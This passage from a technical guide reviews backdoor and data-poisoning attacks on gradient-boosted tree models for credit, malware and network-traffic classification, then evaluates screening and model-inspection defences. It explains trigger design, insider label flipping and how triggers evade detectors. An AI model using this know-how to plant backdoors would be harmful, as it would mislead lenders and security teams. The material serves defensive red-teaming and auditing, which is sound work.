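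The clean and poisoned models also differed in design. Hall's attack notebook loads the clean model under the name "mgbm5". In a companion notebook on the same data, Hall (2020) trains a model with that name, using ten features and constraints that force the predicted risk to rise with payment delays and fall with larger payments. The attack notebook lists the same ten features when it probes the clean model, so the clean model almost certainly had these constraints. The poisoned model used 19 features, and the command that trains it specifies no constraints.

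This matters because the altered records have a delay of 1.5 months. The data records delays in whole months, so no genuine customer has that value. Thresholds of 1.4 and 1.6 divide the genuine customers identically but put an altered record on opposite sides. Even a new model trained on clean data might therefore have treated 1.5 months like one month and given the eight a lower score. An unconstrained model can also predict a lower risk at 1.5 months than at either one or two, which the constraints prevent if the other features stay the same.

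Constraints reduced performance only slightly on this data. In the companion notebook, the best constrained model ranked a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter 78% of the time, compared with 79% for the best unconstrained model. A lender could reasonably choose the constrained model to protect against this sort of attack, but Hall's demonstration doesn't measure how much protection it gives.

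### What a proper control would be

To repeat Hall's demonstration with a control, a tester would divide the table first and alter eight records in the training set only. The control would be a second unconstrained model, trained on the unaltered training set with the same 19 features, settings and random seed.

The tester would then take customers from the test set who had the same payment pattern and defaulted. Both models would score each customer twice, once unchanged and once with the 1.5-month delay and the shared payment amount. If the control's scores also fall when the delay changes to 1.5 months, poisoning did not cause that part of the fall.

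A third model could be trained on data with the same feature edits but the true labels. Hall calls the relabelling "the key" in the code comments, and this model would show whether that is right. Finally, the tester should repeat everything with other random draws of eight records, because one draw may be unusually effective. The notebook includes none of these comparisons and no accuracy figure for the poisoned model.

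### A trigger hidden in malware

Research on backdoors in boosted trees began with Severi and Meyer's experiment, which is much larger than Hall's. Security companies often train malware detectors on files from a shared feed. Anyone can submit files to the feed, and a pool of antivirus programs labels them. An attacker can submit harmless files that contain a trigger, and the antivirus programs will correctly label them as harmless. If the detector learns to associate the trigger with harmless files, the attacker can later add the trigger to malware to evade detection. This is called clean-label poisoning because every label in the training table is correct.

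Severi and colleagues tested the attack on EMBER, a public collection of Windows programs with 2,351 features per file. The training set had 600,000 labelled files, half of them malicious. The detector was a LightGBM model with 100 trees of up to 31 leaves each.

The attack relied on SHAP, a method data scientists use to explain a model's decisions by estimating how much each feature raised or lowered the score. The attacker used it to find the features with the most influence over the model, where altering a few values would have a large effect. SHAP works for any model, so the attack did not require trees to have a gradient.

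The best version of the attack lowered the detector's accuracy on triggered malware from 100% to below 3%, using 6,000 poisoned files (1% of the training set) and a trigger of only 8 features. Accuracy started at 100% because the test counted only malware that the clean model had recognised. Even with 1,500 poisoned files, the detector did worse than random guessing on triggered malware.

Accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, which is fewer than 200 additional errors on the test set of 200,000 files. The false alarm rate also changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so customers would not have complained about blocked programs.

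LightGBM was easier to attack than a neural network trained on the same files. The network generally needed a larger trigger. When 1% of the files were poisoned, the network correctly classified 5% of malware carrying a 32-feature trigger and less than 1% of malware carrying a 128-feature trigger.

### Attackers with less data, access or control

The attacker in those tests could see all the training data and the model, and could change any feature. The researchers then removed these advantages. The table shows results for LightGBM with 1% of the training files poisoned.

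| What the attacker has | Triggered malware that the poisoned model missed |
|---|---|
| All data, the model and all features | More than 97% |
| All features, but a substitute model in place of the real one | About 82% |
| 17 editable features and the model | 41% to 44%, or 17% with the stealthiest trigger |
| 17 editable features and queries to the model | 55% |
| 17 editable features, a substitute model, 20% of the data and the stealthiest trigger | 11% |

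The triggers differ in size and design, so the rows are not a strict ranking. According to the paper, the attacker who could only query the model was slightly weaker than one with full access, but in the table that attacker appears stronger. Results evidently vary by 10 points or more between sets of experiments.

Having less data made little difference on its own. An attacker who designed a 16-feature trigger with 20% of the training data came within about 4 points of one who had all of it. The attack also worked when the attacker had no access to the model and used a neural network as a substitute, so a trigger designed on one kind of model can work on boosted trees.

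Restricting the features made the most difference. Most of EMBER's features are hashed summaries of a file's contents, which an attacker can't easily set to a chosen value. Others depend on each other, so changing one changes the rest. The researchers could freely edit only 17 features in a working program. With those 17, the attacker needed about 12,000 poisoned files to match what the unrestricted attacker achieved with 6,000. The weakest attacker in the table improved from 11% to about 40% when the poisoned share rose to 4%.

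The edited programs also had to keep working. Of the malware files that the researchers managed to edit, 61% to 66% still behaved maliciously when run. All the harmless files kept their harmless label.

The stealthiest trigger combined values that occur together in real harmless files. It was less effective with the 17 features but much harder for screening methods to find. A red team that tests only the most damaging trigger may therefore overestimate how well screening works against a careful attacker.

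### Triggers in network traffic

Severi's doctoral thesis, *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments* (2024), presents the malware attack and a similar attack on models that monitor network traffic. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) describes the network experiments in detail.

The models were trained to recognise traffic from a botnet, a group of hijacked computers controlled by one attacker. Each record summarised 30 seconds of connections to or from a computer, with features such as the number of connections and the bytes sent. The attacker could add connections but could not delete any or control the labels. Adding one connection can change several features, so a trigger had to be a set of plausible connections that together produced the required feature values.

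Against gradient-boosted trees, the attack succeeded in up to 70% of cases with 0.1% of the training records poisoned, and in 95% with 1% poisoned. Triggers based on randomly chosen features gave inconsistent results and usually did worse. Estimating each feature's importance from the attacker's own small dataset worked at least as well on average as querying the real model, so keeping the model secret would not have offered much protection.

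Severi and colleagues also used a good control. For each poisoned model, they trained a clean model on the original data with the same random seed, and they counted an attack as successful only if the clean model had classified the case correctly. They averaged the results over five seeds and also reported the change in F1.

F1 is more informative than accuracy here, because botnet traffic is so rare that the clean model was 99.9% accurate while missing 7.5% of it. The average change in F1 was below 0.037. The researchers call the side effects minimal, but a lender or bank might not. If F1 fell by 0.037 and all of the loss came from missed cases, the model would miss about 14% of the botnet traffic instead of 7.5%.

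Success rates also varied a lot between runs and tended to cluster around a high value and a low one, partly because larger triggers generally had higher success rates. In a smaller dataset of chat and video traffic, 0.1% of the training set was a single record, which is another reason to state budgets as counts rather than percentages.

### CatBack and attackers who control the labels

*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) considers an attacker closer to an insider, who has full access to the training data and can change labels. Earlier backdoors for tables mostly altered numbers. CatBack also alters categories, such as a person's occupation, by converting each category to a number based on how common it is. The attacker can then use a neural network's gradient to design the whole trigger, and convert these numbers back to categories before anyone trains on the table.

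XGBoost has no such gradient, so the researchers designed the trigger on a neural network and used it to poison XGBoost's training data. With 1% of the records poisoned, the reported success rates on XGBoost were about 94% on a bank-marketing table, 100% on a forest-cover table and about 99% on the census table, where the model predicts whether a person has a high income. Accuracy on clean records was at most about 0.6 points below the clean model's on all three tables.

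These success rates call for more caution than Severi's because Tajalli and colleagues count every triggered record that the poisoned model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, including those that a clean model would also assign to it. One of their datasets contains card transactions, of which 99.8% are legitimate. When the attacker's chosen class was "legitimate", the reported success rate was 99.87%. If the triggered records were a random sample of transactions, a model with no backdoor could score nearly as well.

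The trigger's design makes a control even more important. The attacker adjusts the trigger until a clean neural network assigns the altered records to the chosen class. The same trigger might also cause a clean XGBoost model to misclassify them, which would be evasion and require no poisoning.

A comparison in the same paper makes it unlikely that evasion explains everything. The researchers also tried a trigger made of random values within each feature's normal range. With 2% of the records poisoned, it succeeded 99.98% of the time against XGBoost on the census table, slightly more often than CatBack. The trigger was not designed to resemble the high-income class, which contains only 24% of the people in the table. A clean model would be very unlikely to put nearly everyone in that class because of a few random values, so XGBoost must have learned to associate the trigger with the class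 from the poisoned records.

CatBack's elaborate trigger was worth using only against some of the neural networks. On the census data, the random trigger succeeded 53% of the time against TabNet, a neural network for tables, while CatBack succeeded 97% of the time. A red team probably doesn't need a sophisticated attack for a first test of a boosted model, but it can't assume that any trigger will work. A third method succeeded only 19% of the time against XGBoost on the census data.

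CatBack also worked when the attacker had only 10% of the data to design the trigger. With 2% of the training records poisoned, its success rate on XGBoost fell to 95% on the census table and 83% on bank marketing, but stayed above 99% on the three larger tables. The researchers then uploaded poisoned tables to Google's automated training service, which gave no warning about the data. The attack succeeded there at least 97% of the time.

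### What an insider adds

The attackers in the malware and network experiments were outsiders who had to make real files or real traffic. A data engineer can edit the feature table directly, and changing an income or a loan purpose there doesn't break anything. The malware study's worst case, an attacker with access to all the features, is therefore a realistic model of this insider.

An insider who controls the labels should also need fewer records, because a falsely labelled record usually has a larger gradient than a correctly labelled one. None of these experiments compares true and false labels on the same boosted model, so the size of the advantage is unknown. A red team could measure it by testing the same trigger with true labels and then with false ones.

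An insider who can delete records can also remove genuine records that contradict the trigger. Suppose 40 past borrowers have the trigger's combination of values, and all of them defaulted. If an insider adds 20 false records with that combination labelled "repaid", a third of the matching records say "repaid". If the insider first deletes 30 of the genuine records, the share rises to two-thirds. The experiments here don't test deletion.

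How many records an insider could change depends on their role. A budget of 1% of the lender's 100,000 loans is 1,000 records. A data engineer could change that many, but it is far more than a labeller could change unnoticed if a colleague rechecks one case in ten. A 0.1% budget is 100 records. Almost any insider could change the eight records used in Hall's demonstration, so it would be worth repeating with a proper control.

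A backdoor also has to work on live applications. An applicant can choose the loan amount and purpose, but usually can't choose the number of late payments a credit bureau reports. A red team should therefore build its trigger only from values the insider or an accomplice could submit, and send the triggered applications through the same checks as real ones. In Hall's demonstration, a rule that rejects fractions of a month would have blocked the trigger.

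All the experiments above plant a trigger, so their success rates shouldn't be used to estimate how well a targeted attack on unaltered applications would work.

### Reporting the result

The success rate, the clean accuracy and the control run belong in the same table, because each can be misleading alone. Suppose a red team poisons 100 training records and then scores 500 past applicants from the protected test set, all of whom defaulted. The poisoned model and the control model both score each applicant with and without the trigger.

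| | Approved by the control model | Approved by the poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 100 | 105 |
| With the trigger | 130 | 450 |

The attack success rate is 90% by CatBack's definition, because the poisoned model approved 450 of the 500 triggered applicants. But the control model, which was not poisoned, approved 130 of the same applicants. If the poisoned model also approved those 130, the poison changed 320 decisions, and the success rate is 64% of all 500 applicants or 86% of the 370 whom the control refused. The report should always include the counts, because all three percentages describe the same attack.

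The control column also shows that the trigger gained 30 approvals from an unpoisoned model. This is a separate weakness, evasion, which retraining on clean data won't fix.

Next to this table, the report should give both models' accuracy on the whole protected test set and, where the outcome is rare, the share of real defaults or frauds that each model catches. It should also state how many genuine records already had the trigger's combination of values. If only one or two did, high accuracy on clean data is almost no evidence about the backdoor, because the test set hardly covers that combination.

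The results should list each pair of models separately. If four poisoned models approve 95% of the triggered applicants and a fifth approves 20%, the average is 80%, which describes none of them. Estimating how much the approval rate varies between models requires more pairs of models, because any additional applicants would be scored by the same few models.

When an attack targets three named borrowers, the report can list each borrower's score under every control and poisoned model, next to the lender's threshold, because a success rate is of little use for so few cases. It should do the same for a few similar borrowers whom the attack did not target. If their scores fell just as far, the attack has shifted the scores of a whole group, and the lender will lose more money than it would on three bad loans.

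## Screening training records before the model is trained

All the attacks measured so far leave altered records in the training table, where a lender may be able to find them before the next retraining. Screening methods range from simple rules that run in seconds to clustering algorithms that may discard a third of the legitimate data. The methods below are ordered roughly from least to most work, including the time people spend checking legitimate records flagged by mistake.

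### Type, range and duplicate checks

A type check tests whether each value is the kind its column should hold, such as a whole number or a date. A range check tests whether the value lies between set limits. Rules can also link columns, for instance by rejecting any record in which a person's years at an address exceed their age.

A type check would have stopped Hall's credit-card demonstration. All eight altered records have a September payment delay of 1.5 months, while their other five delay columns contain only 0s and 2s. A rule that allows only whole months flags all eight records and no genuine customer. In common data software, a single 1.5 also changes an integer column to a decimal one, which a column-type check would detect.

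The watermark, a payment of 2,323 Taiwan dollars in all eight records, is weaker evidence, since eight customers out of 30,000 could have paid the same amount by coincidence. Searching for combinations of values that have suddenly become more common would be more useful, because the eight records also share the delay of 1.5 months.

A duplicate check ignores the loan number and looks for records that are otherwise identical. It catches fake loans copied from real ones, as well as batches that a job loaded twice. In a table with only a few coarse columns, many honest borrowers will also have identical records. If the table has a column of record weights, that column needs a range check too.

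These rules miss any record whose values are all possible. That includes every ordinary label flip, because "repaid" is a perfectly valid label.

### Comparison with the previous snapshot

One check compares the training table with the version used for the last retraining, matching records by loan number and listing those added, deleted or changed. Records of closed loans should rarely change. Suppose a table of 100,000 loans gains 3,000 new ones in a month, and staff correct 400 old ones. If a clerk also flips the labels of 50 old loans, those flips are 0.05% of the table but 11% of the 450 changes to old records. A reviewer who spends a minute on each change could read all 450 in a working day.

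The problem may show up even sooner in the monthly totals of label changes. If staff normally correct about ten labels a month in each direction, the clerk's flips would bring the total to 60 changes from default to repaid, with still about ten the other way. Breaking the changes down by account, region and loan purpose would narrow the search further.

Snapshot comparison is also the only method here that directly finds deleted records, because the others score only the records still in the table.

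Comparing training records with an older snapshot can't find values that were already false when a loan first entered a snapshot, such as a wrong label that a fraud analyst gave to a new case. The comparison also depends on an old snapshot that the insider could not change.

### Nearest-neighbour label checks

A record's label may be false if it differs from the labels of similar records. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (Ali, Kang and Seneviratne, 2026) describes a simple check that finds the 15 records nearest to each record and flags the record if its label differs from the majority's. The features need to be on a common scale first, because otherwise a $1,000 difference in income would outweigh any difference in the number of late payments.

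The method works best where one label dominates each neighbourhood and the insider adds the other label. For example, if 95% of the files in a neighbourhood are malware, a file falsely labelled harmless stands out.

In lending, the check usually misses defaults that have been relabelled as repaid and flags genuine ones. Suppose 15% of the borrowers in a neighbourhood defaulted, and an insider relabels one of those defaults as repaid. The false label now matches most of its neighbours, so the check has less than one chance in 1,000 of flagging it. The check also flags more than 99% of the genuine defaults, because their neighbours mostly repaid. A lender that deleted the flagged records would remove nearly all its evidence about default.

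The check also fails when an insider flips labels across a whole group. After the earlier attack on the self-employed borrowers, every label in the group was "repaid", so no label differed from the others. Even against Timber's flips, relabelling records to match their neighbours recovered only part of the lost F1.

### Out-of-fold loss and confident learning

The lender can also screen records with a model instead of comparing each one with its neighbours. It divides the table into, say, three parts, trains a model on two and scores the third, then repeats until every record has a score from a model that did not train on it. Ali and colleagues define a record's suspicion as one minus the probability the model gives to its recorded label. Ranking by out-of-fold loss gives the same order.

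*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compares several measures of how much a model's prediction disagrees with a record's label. When there are only two labels, most of these measures rank records identically for any one set of scores, so a lender needn't spend long choosing between them. No method was best in every test on image and tabular data. One of the most reliable averaged each record's predicted probabilities throughout training, without holding any records out. The equivalent for a boosted model would be to average the probabilities predicted for a record after each tree is added, which needs only one training run.

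A lender should rank training records by loss separately for each label. Suppose a model gives a borrower a default risk of 0.3. If the borrower defaulted and an insider changed the label to "repaid", the record has a loss of 0.36, while a correctly labeled default with the same score has a loss of 1.20. In a single ranking, thousands of correctly labeled defaults would come before the falsified record.

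Confident learning deals with this by giving each label its own threshold. The threshold for "default" is the average predicted risk among records with that label, which might be 0.30. The threshold for "repaid" is the average predicted chance of repayment among records with that label, which might be 0.92. A record labelled "repaid" with a predicted risk of 0.40 is suspect, because its predicted risk is higher than the average for recorded defaults. The method also counts such records to estimate how many labels are wrong.

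Confident learning can greatly underestimate the share of wrong labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) applied it to 40,000 scanned documents and reports that a review of the labels found 11.8% wrong or doubtful. Confident learning put the share at between 2% and 6%, depending on the model, and found less than a quarter of the wrong labels at its default settings. These were images, so the numbers don't carry over to loans, but a low estimate doesn't prove that a table is clean.

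Label checks are also harder to use in lending, because an unexpected outcome is usually a true one. Suppose 5,000 borrowers have a predicted default risk of about 0.40, and 3,000 of them repaid. If an insider relabels 50 of the 2,000 defaults as repaid, confident learning would flag all 3,050 records labelled "repaid", but fewer than 2% of those labels would be false. Label checks are much more useful in malware detection, where the features nearly determine the label.

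Like the neighbour check, out-of-fold scoring can miss flipped labels that are concentrated in one group. If an insider has flipped all 300 defaults among the self-employed borrowers, then with three folds each model trains on about 200 of the flips and learns to predict the same false label for the other 100. One remedy is to put all of an analyst's cases in the same fold, so that the model scoring them has trained only on other people's labels. Another is to train the scoring model on a trusted set of records.

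Combining many methods may not help much. Ali and colleagues trained a small neural network to weight eight detectors based on each table's characteristics, and on average the weighted combination did about as well as confident learning alone.

### Isolation Forest

Isolation Forest looks for unusual records without using their labels. It picks a feature and a threshold at random, splits the records there, and repeats this until each record is alone. It runs the whole process many times and averages the number of splits each record needed. A borrower with an income of $5 million may be alone after three splits, while a typical borrower needs far more.

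The method runs quickly and can detect a backdoor if the trigger makes the poisoned records unusual. It can't detect a label flip, because flipping a label doesn't change the features.

Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, measured how much this depends on the trigger. They trained LightGBM on 120,000 files from EMBER 2018, the malware collection used in the earlier experiments, and on 208,000 files from its 2024 successor. They poisoned 1% of the records, leaving the labels correct, and set Isolation Forest to flag 2%. The table compares a trigger made of rare values with three made of more common values.

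| Trigger | Attack success, 2018 | Poison recall, 2018 | Attack success, 2024 | Poison recall, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Ordinary values | 43% to 87% | 0% to 1% | 67% to 99% | 0% to 10% |

The success rates are for models trained without screening. Screening would remove every record with the rare trigger, so the attack that uses it should fail. It would leave at least 90% of the records with ordinary triggers, and those attacks would probably work almost as well. Clean accuracy did not reveal the attacks, since it varied by less than 0.4 percentage points between triggers on either dataset.

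These figures come from the stronger of two versions of the attack. In the weaker version, the ordinary triggers succeeded 6% to 47% of the time on the 2018 data and 3% to 11% of the time on the 2024 data. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the success rates of some ordinary triggers varied widely between runs. The researchers altered feature values directly, as a data engineer could, and did not build working programs.

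Detection was even worse in the CatBack experiments, in which the attacker also changed labels. Tajalli and colleagues ran Isolation Forest on a poisoned census table, where it flagged 520 records but none of the 520 poisoned ones. On the much larger forest-cover table, it flagged 9,296 records, and again none were poisoned. Flagging the same number of records at random would have caught about 10 poisoned records in the first table and 186 in the second, so the poisoned records evidently looked more typical than the clean ones.

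### Density clustering

Clustering can help find poisoned records that share a trigger, because they may be suspiciously similar to each other even if none of them is unusual alone. HDBSCAN finds groups of closely packed records, and the defender doesn't have to specify the number of groups in advance. The defender does have to decide which groups to distrust, because honest data forms tight clusters too. For example, a thousand borrowers with the same standard car loan may look very alike.

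The minimum cluster size limits what the method can find. In the 2021 malware study, Severi and colleagues set it at 1% of the harmless files, or 3,000 files. At the same percentage, a cluster among a lender's 90,000 repaid loans would need at least 900 records, so 100 poisoned records could not form their own cluster. A lower minimum would produce many more clusters of legitimate records to check.

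HDBSCAN did better than Isolation Forest on some of the less conspicuous triggers in Utomo's experiments. It found between 27% and 44% of the poisoned records for two of those triggers, and between 64% and 77% for two of the most conspicuous ones. The paper doesn't report how many good files HDBSCAN removed.

Severi, Boboila and colleagues, in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, built a more elaborate defence, using a similar clustering method called OPTICS. They tested it on the botnet traffic from the earlier experiments. It works in five steps:

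1. Keep only the few features that matter most to a simple decision tree. In the experiments, this reduced about 1,100 features to four.
2. Cluster the records labelled harmless, and assume that the largest cluster is clean.
3. Train a model on that cluster and the malicious records, and measure its average loss on each remaining cluster.
4. Add the clusters with the lowest loss to the clean data, retrain, and repeat until the clean data includes 80% of the clusters.
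5. Discard the other clusters, or "patch" them by overwriting their most important features with values from the clean data.

Without the defence, the attack on gradient-boosted trees succeeded between 51% and 88% of the time, depending on the share of poisoned records. Discarding the suspicious clusters cut this to between 0% and 6%. F1 was between 0.86 and 0.97 afterwards, so in the worst case the model probably made substantially fewer correct detections. Patching kept F1 between 0.91 and 0.95, but the attack still succeeded up to 11% of the time.

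A stealthier trigger evaded the screening more often, with 31% to 65% of its poisoned records ending up in the supposedly clean data, but it was also less effective. The same defence left a neural network with an F1 of only 0.46 to 0.65, so a good result on boosted trees is weak evidence about other models.

The defence needs no trusted set, which is an advantage in security, where checking files takes experts. But it assumes all the poisoned records have the same label and share a pattern in the most important features. A lender that suspected a backdoor that approves bad applicants could apply the defence to loans labelled "repaid". The tests did not cover scattered label flips, which share no such pattern.

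### Spectral signatures

Spectral signatures look for a direction in the data along which the poisoned records stand apart. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes the usual procedure. It trains a model, takes the model's internal representation of each record, and averages these for each label. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard piece of matrix algebra, to find the direction in which the records differ most from that average. A record's score is

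((r − m) · v)²

where r is its representation, m is the average for its label, and v is the direction. The defender removes the records with the highest scores.

The method comes from image recognition, where a neural network's internal representation may separate poisoned images from clean ones. Boosted trees have no comparable representation, so the malware researchers used the most important features instead. In a loan table, the direction of greatest variation may correspond to loan size, and the method would then remove the records of the largest borrowers.

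Spectral signatures seem to work poorly even on neural networks for security data. In one of the botnet tests, 5% of the training records were poisoned, and removing the 1,000 most suspicious records caught 54 poisoned ones on average, compared with about 50 if the records had been removed at random. Against CatBack, spectral signatures failed in more than 75% of cases on neural networks, even though the researchers gave the method the true share of poisoned records.

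For LightGBM, Utomo and colleagues detected between 59% and 98% of the poisoned records for the two most conspicuous triggers, but only 1% to 10% for two of the less conspicuous ones.

### What three screens removed from the malware data

In 2021, Severi and colleagues ran all three methods on the same malware training data, which included 6,000 files they had poisoned and roughly 300,000 good ones. The last column shows LightGBM's accuracy on malware carrying the trigger, before and after screening.

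| Trigger | Screen | Poisoned files removed | Good files removed | Accuracy on triggered malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 59% to 99% |
| Rare values | HDBSCAN | 3,825 | 102,251 | 59% to 74% |
| Rare values | Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 59% to 71% |
| Stealthiest | Isolation Forest | 204 | 8,927 | 83% to 84% |
| Stealthiest | HDBSCAN | 1,607 | 115,282 | 83% to 84% |
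| Stealthiest | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 83% to 79% |

After the researchers reduced the data to the 32 most important features, Isolation Forest removed all the files with the rare trigger, along with about 4% of the good files. With all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files, because a few odd values were hard to detect among more than 2,000 others.

None of the screens did noticeably better than chance against the stealthiest trigger. HDBSCAN removed 27% of the poisoned files and 38% of the good ones, so removing files at random would have been more effective. Spectral signatures removed 5% of the poisoned files and 15% of the good ones, and the model then did slightly worse on triggered malware, though that drop may be due to chance.

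The table shows how many clean records are lost but not the model's accuracy on clean records. A lender needs both, because losing 38% of the clean records could do more damage than the attack.

### How many good records a screen removes

Suppose 1,000 of a lender's 100,000 records are poisoned, and a screen removes the 2,000 most suspicious. If the screen catches every poisoned record (100% recall), half the records it removes are good. At 6% recall, it removes 60 poisoned records and 1,940 good ones, leaving 940 poisoned records in the training data.

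| Poisoned records in the table | Poison recall | Poisoned records left | Good records removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 6% | 940 | 1,940 |
| 50 | 100% | 0 | 1,950 |
| 0 | Not applicable | 0 | 2,000 |

At 6% recall, the screen finds three times as many poisoned records as random removal, which would have found 20. It is still nearly useless, because the poisoned share of the table falls only from 1% to 0.96%. The last row shows the usual situation, since most tables a lender screens will contain no deliberate poison.

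Pickler and colleagues note that removing suspect records can improve a model even when detection is imperfect, because false labels often hurt the model more than the lost data would have helped it. This is plausible when a large share of the removed records are false, but hard to believe when 97% of them are good.

### Why rare but honest customers go first

Isolation Forest removes unusual records, which can include those of honest customers, such as farmers who are paid once a year, recent immigrants with no credit history, or people borrowing for an uncommon purpose. Losing 2% of the good records would hardly matter if they were a random 2%, but these losses are concentrated among unusual customers.

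Suppose a table includes records for 300 farmers and the screen removes 120 of them. That is 40% of the farmers' records but 2% of the whole table. The model will then have less data on farmers to learn from, and any poison left in their records will have more effect. In the earlier calculation, one label flip moved the value of a leaf with 10 borrowers by 0.286. If screening removes four of the honest borrowers, the same flip moves it by 0.4.

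This problem is even worse in fraud detection. Tajalli and colleagues mention that Isolation Forest is a common tool for finding fraud, so a bank that uses it to clean training data may delete the fraud cases its model needs to learn from.

Sending flagged records to a reviewer is usually safer than deleting them automatically. Reviewing 2,000 records at five minutes each would take about 167 hours, so the lender may want to start with those that are new or have changed since the last snapshot. In the example above, 3,450 of the 100,000 records were new or changed. If the flags are unrelated to recent changes, only about 70 of the 2,000 flagged records would be among them, and a reviewer could check those in a day. Starting with these records assumes that earlier reviews caught any older poison.

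### Setting the threshold

Most of these methods produce a score, and someone has to decide how high a score is suspicious. Published tests often make this look easier than it is. For example, Pickler and colleagues flag exactly as many records as there are false labels. This is a fair way to compare methods, but a lender doesn't know how many of its labels are false.

A trusted set of records gives a better starting point for choosing the flagging threshold. If the lender has 2,000 trusted records and can tolerate flagging 0.5% of good ones, it can set the threshold at the score that only ten trusted records exceed. It should then expect about 500 false alarms in a clean table of 100,000 records. The trusted set has to contain the same mix of customers as the full table, or the false alarms will be concentrated in the groups missing from the trusted set.

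The lender should keep that score fixed from month to month, so that a change in the number of flagged records can serve as a warning. If the number is usually around 500 and suddenly rises to 900, someone should find out why, though the cause could be a new loan product rather than an attack. A screen that always flags the top 2% can't give this warning, because it will flag 2,000 records whether the table is clean or badly poisoned.

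The threshold also needs testing against known poison. The red team can alter records in an isolated copy of the data, in the ways its insider profile allows, and the referee can measure poison recall separately for each kind of attack. The referee should also report the share of good records flagged in each customer group, and fix the threshold before seeing the final test results.

### Who should run the screen

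The person who owns the data should not run the screen, because that person may be the insider. A data engineer who controls the screen could raise the threshold, exempt a batch of records or delete the list of flags. Even an engineer who could only see the scores might learn which alterations go unnoticed.

Even an honest data owner is a poor choice to run the screen, because many flagged records will be the owner's own mistakes, which the owner may be tempted to dismiss as harmless. Someone from risk or internal audit can run it instead, reading the snapshot directly and keeping the threshold and scores private. That person will still need the owner to explain odd records, but should save the full list of flags before asking.

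## Finding tampering through the trained model

Screening will miss some altered records, so the lender should also examine the model trained on them. Many attacks leave accuracy unchanged, as *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) notes, so it is more useful to check which scores changed and which training records caused the changes.

### Comparing model versions

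A lender can compare how last month's model and the new one score the same trusted records. This requires the borrowers' features but not their outcomes. Because both models score the same people, a change in who applies can't affect the result.

Retraining alone will move some scores, so the lender also needs to retrain several control models on last month's snapshot. Suppose the trusted set has 2,000 borrowers, 40 of them self-employed in one region. Last month's model gave those 40 an average default risk of 15%, the control models gave between 14% and 16%, and the new model gives 9%. Retraining alone is very unlikely to explain that drop. But the drop lowers the average for all 2,000 borrowers by only 0.12 percentage points, so the lender has to compare averages by segment.

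Nobody knows in advance which segment to look at. One solution is to train a small decision tree to predict the change in each borrower's score from the borrower's features, since its leaves will pick out the groups whose scores moved most. Among hundreds of groups, a few will move a lot by chance, so the fair comparison is between the largest movement in the new model and the largest in each control run. With 19 control runs, the new model's largest movement would exceed all of theirs by chance about one time in 20.

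The new snapshot also contains a month of new loans, which can change scores without any tampering. A different control run can account for this by training on last month's records as they stood then, plus the new loans. Any difference between this control and the new model, beyond ordinary retraining variation, comes from edits and deletions among the old records. If the insider altered the new loans, though, the control is poisoned too.

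An insider who alters a few records every month could keep each monthly change within the normal range. Comparing the new model with one from a year ago would help detect this.

The trusted set has to be clean. *SAGE* (2026) cites earlier tests on images in which five defences that relied on a trusted set failed when less than 1% of it was poisoned. Comparing scores is less fragile because it doesn't use the labels, but an insider who could edit the trusted set could remove the borrowers whose scores would reveal the attack.

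### Risk curves

A partial dependence curve shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To draw it for late payments, the tester sets the number of late payments to 0 for every borrower, averages the model's risk scores, and repeats this for 1, 2, 3 and so on. The curve should rise. If it dips at exactly 4, the model learned from the training data that four late payments are safer than three.

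Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019), in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, planted a backdoor in models that detect network attacks. The trigger was a small variation in a counter that normally stays constant throughout a connection. The neural network's curve for that variation had a deep notch at low values, where the model scored traffic as harmless for no apparent reason. But the curve for the counter's average value looked just as odd without any poisoning, because attack and normal traffic in the dataset tended to have different values. A lender can rule out some of these false alarms by comparing the curve with the same one for last month's model.

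The tester also has to choose carefully which values to plot. In Hall's credit-card demonstration, the altered records had a payment delay of 1.5 months, which a curve drawn only at whole months would skip. A tree model's curve is flat between adjacent thresholds, so testing one value in each interval covers the whole curve.

Partial dependence can also create impossible borrowers, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, whose scores mean little. A related method, accumulated local effects, avoids most of these cases by using only borrowers whose real value for the feature is close to the one being tested.

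Neither kind of curve is likely to reveal a narrow backdoor. The trigger in the earlier example combined a boat loan, a request for exactly $9,000 and 11 years in the same job. When the tester sets every loan's purpose to "boat", only about 1 borrower in 2,000 has the other two values, so a backdoor that lowers those borrowers' predicted risk by 40 percentage points lowers the curve by 0.02 points. Setting the amount as well makes the drop 0.8 points, and setting all three makes it 40. But a table with 20 features has 1,140 sets of three, each with many combinations of values, so a tester is unlikely to find the right one by browsing.

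### SHAP values

SHAP values divide a prediction among the borrower's features. The method starts from the model's average output and reveals the features one at a time, recording how much each one changes the expected output. Because these changes depend on the order, it averages them over all orders. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) found a way to compute these averages exactly for tree models without trying every order.

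For example, suppose the average log-odds of default are −2, and a simpler backdoor lowers them to −5 for boat loans of exactly $9,000. Knowing only the purpose or only the amount leaves the expected output at about −2. If the method reveals the purpose first, the purpose gets a change of 0 and the amount gets −3. The reverse order swaps these values, so each feature's SHAP value is the average, −1.5. A loan officer who saw "boat" and "$9,000" listed as the main reasons for an approval would have good reason to question it.

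Averages also hide the trigger's effect, because if 100 of 100,000 training records carry the trigger, they add only 0.0015 to the average size of the SHAP value for loan purpose. Lundberg and colleagues recommend plotting one dot per person instead, which makes rare, large effects visible. The plot has to include the training records, because a trusted set may contain no borrowers with the trigger. Faster algorithms such as the one in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) make it easier to run SHAP on a whole training table.

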